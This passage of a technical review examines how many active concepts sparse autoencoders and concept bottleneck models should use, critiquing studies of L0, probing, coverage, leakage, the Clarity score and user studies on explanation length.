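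The paper concludes that most published SAEs activate too few concepts, since an L0 below 100 is common even for large models. This is plausible for SAEs like the paper's, but we can't infer the right L0 for other networks or dictionary sizes from an optimum of about 200 in a few layers of two small models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that where their score has a broad minimum, it can rule out an L0 that is clearly too low but can't identify the best one. It also matches probing performance imperfectly, especially at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other tests, and think it is most useful where no labelled tasks exist, as with networks trained on biological or chemical data. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well on the artificial data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

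Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that SAEs with a higher L0 give better probes. They tested SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection on layer 20 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. For each of 113 tasks, they picked the concepts whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. Dictionary size hardly mattered, though smaller dictionaries did very slightly better.

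Kantamneni et al. report no peak at an L0 of around 200, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the collection may contain few SAEs beyond the peak. Two of the SAEs they analyzed in detail, both with about 131,000 concepts, had L0s of 114 and 193.

Better probes are also only indirect evidence of better concepts. In one task, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room". Using a single concept, it scored at least 0.99 on English texts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the concept did not activate on the French phrase. The concept was specific to the English phrase, but the original test could not distinguish it from a concept for living rooms.

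A high L0 also did not make SAEs competitive with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each task, they used the method that performed best on validation data. This was an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly with SAE probes included.

### Human-labelled concepts in image models

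Rocchi and colleagues tested SAEs on image models against human-named concepts. They trained a CBM on the same network activations and used its concept directions as a partial reference, since an SAE may also contain many concepts that the CBM lacks. An SAE should be able to rebuild each CBM direction by adding up a few of its own.

Three of their measures matter here. Coverage is the share of the CBM directions, by squared length, that the SAE's directions can rebuild. Geometric alignment measures how closely individual SAE concepts point in the same direction as individual CBM concepts. The F1 score compares the 20 strongest SAE concepts on each image, after matching them to CBM concepts, with the 20 strongest CBM concepts. These are the results for TopK SAEs with 8,192 concepts, trained on ResNet50's activations for bird photographs:

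| Active concepts per image | Coverage | Geometric alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.099 |
| about 41 | 0.62 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| about 98 | 0.77 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| about 291 | 0.84 | 0.062 | 0.074 |

Activating more concepts improved coverage but generally reduced alignment, which is how closely individual concepts match human-labelled ones. For DINOv2 on the ImageNet photo collection, alignment fell from 0.177 to 0.074 as the fraction of active concepts rose from about 0.1% to 10%. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, however, alignment rose slightly before falling.

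(The last row comes from an SAE with k set to about 819. Only 291 concepts were active on average, so even for a TopK SAE it is worth measuring L0.)

According to the paper's text, F1 also improves as more concepts become active, but in its results F1 falls on bird photographs for all three image models and changes little on ImageNet. The recommended share of active concepts, about "0.01–0.05%", is probably meant to be a fraction of 0.01 to 0.05, or 82 to 410 of the 8,192 concepts, since 0.01% would be less than one concept per image.

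The gain in coverage does not necessarily mean that the concepts are better. With 4,096 concepts and the fraction active set to 0.5%, an untrained SAE had a coverage of 0.65 on the bird photographs, while a trained one had 0.25. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions spread out widely and can therefore rebuild almost anything, so they advise reading all their measures together. A higher L0 might likewise raise coverage partly by spreading out the learned directions, without improving the concepts.

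### A larger test from 2026

*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, repeats the test on more realistic artificial data. Some of its 16,384 features form hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The true L0 is 34, and they trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Each SAE had only 4,096 concepts, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer concepts than the network has features.

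This time, no L0 gave clean concepts. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 when each concept was used to detect its closest feature. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Raising L0 made concepts miss fewer appearances of their feature but caused more false alarms. The right L0 may therefore be necessary for correct concepts, but it is not enough when the dictionary is too small for all the features.

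The benchmark gives another reason not to judge SAEs by reconstruction error. The Matryoshka SAEs had the best concepts but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose concepts one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest error but poor concepts. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs learned to exploit the overlaps, which improved their reconstruction but made their concepts worse.

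SAEs with the same L0 can also differ greatly in how evenly they spread activation across their concepts. Chaudhry and colleagues report that at an L0 of about 128, a tenth of a TopK SAE's concepts accounted for 86% of its total activation. Their training method, which penalises highly active concepts more strongly, spread activation more evenly.

### Whether a true L0 exists outside toy models

Artificial data has a true L0 because researchers decide what the features are and when each one is active. Applying the idea of a true L0 to a real network requires several assumptions that may be false.

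The number of concepts present on an input depends on the threshold we choose for calling a feature on, because even the activations of human-labelled concepts overlap heavily with noise, as we saw earlier. It also depends on the level of detail, and there is no single correct level. A photograph of a golden retriever might activate one feature for the breed, or separate features for the breed, dogs and animals. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they give counts of one and three.

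The idea also assumes that each feature has one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers a case where a behaviour such as reasoning is spread over many dimensions but usually comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait". In its simplified mathematical model, an L1 penalty favours the cue, and the share of the behaviour that the SAE recovers shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The model leaves out much of how SAEs train, but in the case it describes, counting active features would count the cue and largely miss the behaviour.

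Even if all these assumptions hold, one average L0 may not suit every concept. At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly each concept direction lined up with arbitrary inputs. A direction that doesn't mix concepts should line up only weakly with most inputs. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the values were widely spread, which suggests mixing. At 200, they were close to zero. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a separate group was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some concepts and too high for others.

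The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for one correct value. The evidence against a low L0 includes a proof, experiments with known features, and a drop in probing performance at low L0 in both language models. For real networks, it seems safer to look for a range of acceptable values. We can't use description length to find this range for a dictionary of fixed size, because the SAEs being compared must have similar errors, and the error changes with L0.

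### Whether to state the best L0 as a count or a fraction

Someone who has found a good L0 and wants to train a larger dictionary could keep either the number or the fraction of active concepts the same. Neither was exactly right in the earlier 50-feature data, where the best L0 was 7.6 for a dictionary of 25 concepts and 11 for one of 50.

The probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues favour measuring sparsity by the number of active concepts rather than the fraction of the dictionary that is active. Their dictionaries had roughly 16,000, 131,000 and a million concepts, so the same L0 corresponds to fractions that differ by a factor of up to about 60. If the fraction mattered instead of the number, dictionary size should have had a large effect on the results.

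Rocchi and colleagues varied dictionary size and the number of active concepts in separate experiments. Combining their results for ResNet50 lets us compare the two options:

| Dictionary size | Active concepts (approx.) | Fraction active | Coverage, birds | Coverage, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 8,192 | 10 | 0.12% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
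| 8,192 | 20 | 0.24% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 8,192 | 41 | 0.5% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16,384 | 82 | 0.5% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 8,192 | 98 | 1.2% | 0.77 | 0.94 |

In the four rows with a fraction of 0.5%, coverage ranges from 0.07 to 0.79 on birds and from 0.03 to 0.94 on ImageNet. Rows with similar counts have much closer coverages, although the larger dictionary does somewhat better at counts of 10 and 20. Coverage has the weaknesses described above, but it clearly follows the count more closely than it follows the fraction.

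A constant fraction also gives absurd results for very large dictionaries. An L0 of 200 is 0.6% of a dictionary with 32,768 concepts. The same fraction of 1,048,576 concepts would be 6,400 active concepts per token, almost three times the 2,304 numbers in the Gemma-2-2b activation they describe. It makes more sense to state the best L0 as a count together with the dictionary size. That count is a reasonable starting point for a larger dictionary, and the search should then move towards somewhat higher values.

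## Sparsity and correct concepts in concept bottleneck models

For most SAEs, nobody knows which concepts should be active on an input. Some datasets used for concept bottleneck models (CBMs) have human labels for the concepts each image shows, so we can check whether a model that activates few concepts activates the right ones. First, we need to distinguish two properties of CBMs that papers call sparsity.

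### Sparse activations and sparse class weights

A CBM usually computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the concept activations, and predicts the class with the highest score:

score of class c = w_c1 z₁ + w_c2 z₂ + … + w_cK z_K + b_c

If the activations z are sparse, few concepts are active on an image, and if the weights w are sparse, each class depends on few concepts. Many papers control only the sparsity of the weights. For example, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) tunes its models to have 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) calls the average number of non-zero weights per class the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) and recommends comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a user can easily inspect every concept behind a decision.

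But a prediction can depend on many concepts even if each class depends on few. Suppose a classifier has three bird species and six concepts, and each species' score uses two concepts of its own. The NEC is 2, but if all six activations are non-zero on a photograph, all six affect which species gets the highest score.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, measured how large this effect is. They count a concept as used on an image if its activation is non-zero and at least one class gives it a non-zero weight. These are their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

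| Model | Concepts | Used per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 4,521 | 4,238 | 78.1% |
| VLG-CBM (NEC of 5) | 4,300 | 3,019 | 78.8% |
| Schrodi and colleagues, no selection | 3,000 | 3,000 | 79.8% |
| Schrodi and colleagues, TopK selection | 3,000 | 42 | 79.3% |

With five weights for each of 1,000 classes, VLG-CBM has 5,000 links between concepts and classes, enough to connect most of its concepts to at least one class. The last two models find their concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation and score them by their similarity to the network's activations. These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so a model without a selection step uses every concept. Adding the TopK step lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. On the bird photographs of CUB, the same method still uses 64 of its 200 concepts.

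This way of counting is strict because it includes concepts with a tiny influence on a class the model was never likely to predict. Schrodi and colleagues also counted how many concepts make up 95% of the total contribution to the predicted class, ignoring signs. On ImageNet, the average was 8.8 concepts without selection and 5.0 with it. By this measure, the two models differ by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of about 70 in the table.

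Many small contributions can together change a model's prediction. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in several CBMs trained on CUB. This changed 49% of predictions for a label-free CBM, but only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with five weights per class. A list of the top five concepts can therefore be a poor explanation of a model that uses many more.

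The number of weights is the relevant measure for understanding a model's general rule for a species, but understanding a single prediction requires a count for that prediction. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) proposes such a count, the Number of Contributing Concepts, as an extension of NEC.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

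Leakage is another reason to limit the number of concepts. It occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names describe. The classifier can learn to use this information, and the model is then accurate for reasons that its explanations do not show.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that if a model has at least as many random concept directions as the network has activations, a linear classifier that uses only the concept scores can reproduce any linear classifier trained on the activations. With fewer concepts, their upper bound on the error falls linearly as concepts are added.

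A low NEC makes it harder for random concepts to reach high accuracy but does not prevent it. At an NEC of 5, random concepts reached 25% accuracy on CUB with CLIP as the underlying network. With ResNet-18 they reached 69%, compared with 54% for a label-free CBM with named concepts and 76% for VLG-CBM.

Park tested for leakage by training CBMs on concept labels that had been shuffled between images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The label-free CBM was almost as accurate as with the true labels, while a hard CBM, which passes on only zeros and ones, performed at or near chance.

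Sparse weights also do not ensure that the concepts in an explanation are visible in the image. Schrodi and colleagues checked this for the example images in their paper. In seven images that the models classified correctly, 31 of their own model's 35 top concepts were visible, compared with 15 for VLG-CBM and 12 for the label-free CBM. The sample is very small, and they chose the examples themselves.

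### The Clarity score

Panousis and Marcos propose a score, Clarity, that combines sparsity with a check on whether the active concepts are correct. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Sparsity (S) is the fraction of concepts that are inactive on an image, averaged over images.
- Precision (P) is the share of a model's active concepts that people marked as present in the image, also averaged. An image with no active concepts gets a precision of 0.
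- Accuracy (A) is the share of images that the model assigns to the right class.

Clarity is their harmonic mean:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A low value reduces a harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average, so a model cannot make up for wrong concepts by being very sparse. With S = 0.98, P = 0.18 and A = 0.59, Clarity is 0.36, while the ordinary average is 0.58.

The experiments used CUB and SUN, with the datasets' 312 and 102 attributes as concepts. The concept scores came either from a predictor trained on the human labels or from CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, which needs no labels. A second component then learned which concepts to switch on for each image. It was trained with an L1 penalty, an approximation of L0, or a "Bernoulli" method that learns a probability for each switch and strongly favours "off".

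A concept counts as active if its switch value reaches a threshold, τ. This threshold was chosen by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, retraining the classifier, and keeping the value with the highest Clarity on validation data. The appendix instead lists 17 unevenly spaced thresholds, starting at 0.0001, so it is unclear which ones were searched. The table shows some contrasting results, with the number of active concepts calculated from the sparsity. The first row uses a smaller version of CLIP than the others.

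| Model | Sparsity | Active concepts | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP scores, L1 | 0.980 | 6 | 0.181 | 58.7% | 0.36 | 88.2% |
| CUB, CLIP scores, L0 | 0.837 | 51 | 0.153 | 83.2% | 0.33 | 78.5% |
| CUB, predictor, L0 | 0.843 | 49 | 0.339 | 80.0% | 0.56 | 84.8% |
| CUB, predictor, Bernoulli | 0.966 | 11 | 0.538 | 77.5% | 0.72 | 90.2% |
| SUN, CLIP scores, L0 | 0.557 | 45 | 0.104 | 65.1% | 0.23 | 58.3% |
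| SUN, predictor, Bernoulli | 0.874 | 13 | 0.345 | 56.4% | 0.51 | 89.5% |

The sparsest model, in the first row, activates about six concepts per photograph, and only about one of them is correct. About a tenth of CUB's attributes are present in an average photograph, so picking concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.10. The model in the second row recognises species best, but its precision is even lower. Panousis and Marcos describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability, in which a model uses concepts that help distinguish the classes even if they are wrong for the image.

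Within a single model, making the activations sparser usually makes them more precise. For an ordinary CBM with no learned switches, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9 increased precision from 0.35 to 0.65 and then to 0.88, but reduced accuracy from 79% to 62% and then to 15%. Sparsity is much less informative about precision when we compare models that get their concept scores in different ways.

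The paper mistakenly understates the Clarity of this ordinary CBM. It reports 0.63 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.72 for the best Bernoulli model, but 0.63 is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy alone. The definition of Clarity also includes sparsity, which raises the ordinary CBM's score to 0.71. Without sparsity, both models score 0.63. By Clarity, the learned switches are therefore hardly better than a simple threshold, although they have higher accuracy and lower precision.

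The sparsity term also has little influence when there are many concepts. If the best Bernoulli model had 51 active concepts instead of 11, with the same precision and accuracy, its Clarity would fall only from 0.72 to 0.69. In a dictionary of 10,000 concepts, the same change would lower Clarity by less than 0.001, even though a reader would have nearly five times as many concepts to go through.

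### Why binary accuracy misleads

Papers often check concepts with binary accuracy (last column above), the share of all present-or-absent judgements that a model gets right. When most concepts are absent, a model can score well by rarely activating anything. On CUB, a model that never activated any concept would score about 90%, which is higher than the first model in the table and almost as high as the best one.

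Models with similar binary accuracy can also differ greatly in precision. With the smaller version of CLIP and an L1 penalty, the model with CLIP scores had a binary accuracy of 88.2% and a precision of 0.18, while the model with a trained predictor had a binary accuracy of 89.1% and a precision of 0.44.

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) used the Jaccard index to avoid this problem. The index divides the number of concepts that are both active and present by the number that are active, present or both, so concepts that are correctly inactive do not count. One of the paper's models had a binary accuracy of 81.0% on CUB but a Jaccard index of only 17.6%. Unlike precision, the Jaccard index penalises a model for missing concepts that are present. Precision may be better if an explanation only has to name a few relevant concepts.

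### The human study of Clarity

To test whether Clarity matches people's judgements, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 participants online, without requiring expertise in birds. Each participant judged 30 images from CUB. For each image, they saw up to 70 of a model's active concepts, along with how strongly each concept supported or opposed the predicted species. They then rated how likely the prediction was to be right, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

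| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

In a regression with both Clarity and sparsity, the standardised coefficient was 0.974 for Clarity and 0.001 for sparsity (p = 0.993). The paper concludes that Clarity is the only meaningful driver of trust.

However, these correlations rest on only eight models, since the study used 100 images and 800 pairs of an image and a model's concepts. The published p-values also fit a sample of eight. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for Clarity's correlation runs from about 0.86 to above 0.99. This range includes precision's correlation of 0.94, so the study cannot show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

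The eight models also fall into two distinct groups. Those with a trained predictor averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those with CLIP scores averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates these groups will correlate strongly with trust. The study therefore gives good evidence that people find concepts from a trained predictor more convincing than concepts from CLIP, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

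The regression provides little evidence about sparsity, partly because Clarity already includes it. If sparsity rises while Clarity stays constant, precision or accuracy has to fall, so the coefficient does not isolate the effect of showing fewer concepts. The estimate is also imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.34, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

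Panousis and Marcos report that leaving sparsity out of Clarity gives the same correlation with trust, 0.9749. Two different formulas would be unlikely to agree to four decimal places. The average Clarity of 0.25 for the CLIP-based models is also below the range of 0.32 to 0.40 for such models on CUB in the main results. Without the sparsity term, those values would be between 0.25 and 0.31. The study may therefore have used the version without sparsity throughout, as the paper does for the ordinary CBM.

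Trust also differs from understanding. The score is an average over all images, including those the model got wrong, so a model with convincing explanations for its mistakes would score well. The negative correlation with accuracy, though not statistically significant, is a reason for caution.

### Problems with the bird labels

Precision is only as reliable as the labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that only one person labelled each photograph and that some labels describe parts of the bird that are not visible. Some concepts counted as wrong may therefore be right.

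Many CBM papers instead use labels made by a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. These agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Yet standard CBMs reach about 95% concept accuracy on the majority-vote labels, which requires predicting what is typical of the species, including concepts that the photograph does not show. Panousis and Marcos avoid this problem by using the labels for individual photographs.

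The audit also suggests that the accuracy term in Clarity can reward a model for using information that its concepts' names do not express. Classifiers that received only the human labels for 112 concepts identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues treat this as a reference point and not a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and leave out visual detail. Still, CBMs often exceed 70% with the same concepts, and some of the difference comes from information outside the concepts' named meanings.

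A concept can also be correct for the wrong reason, which precision cannot detect. The audit blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. In a concept embedding model, a type of CBM that represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score, the average fall was only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part of the bird lowered the score almost as much, and blurring a random area lowered it about half as much. The model's score for a curved beak, for example, mostly did not depend on the beak, even though the score might be right.

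### How many concepts people accept

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) provide the most widely cited evidence on the number of concepts in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. They divided 125 online participants into groups that saw either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images. Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in a photograph of a scene, and all participants guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

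| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows the class that scored highest given the concepts they had marked. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but made practically no difference to how well people could predict the model's output.

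Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing that the longer ones matched the model's predictions more often. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

The number 32 is a rough guide at best, because it depends on the options offered and the study did not test how well people work with more than 32 concepts. It also does not correspond directly to L0, because participants had to check every concept, even the absent ones. A CBM does this checking itself and can show only the active concepts. A limit on how many concepts people have to check is therefore closer to a limit on dictionary size than to a limit on L0.

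Later papers sometimes present the limit of 32 concepts as more certain than it is. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls 32 a "strict upper bound" and says that people were most accurate with 8 concepts. That is true for recognising concepts, but when people predicted the model's output, the advantage of using 8 concepts was about one percentage point, far too small to matter given how much participants varied.

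More recent user studies of CBMs have not settled the question, because they did not vary the number of concepts. Schrodi and colleagues asked ten people with a background in machine learning to compare explanations from their model and a label-free CBM. Participants preferred the new model in about two thirds of cases, but every explanation showed five concepts. Their most common reason was that the concepts were relevant to the prediction.

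Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 12 dermatology clinicians diagnose skin conditions and 104 other people play blackjack, with advice from a CBM. They put the concepts in a scrollable list so that people saw fewer of them at first. Participants agreed with the models more often when they were given concept explanations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Being able to change the concept scores often increased their trust, which was sometimes misplaced.

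More direct evidence on explanation length comes from outside concept models. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared a shorter and a longer explanation of the same automated scheduling decision. In one group, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand. In another group, where the two explanations differed more in length, 81% did.
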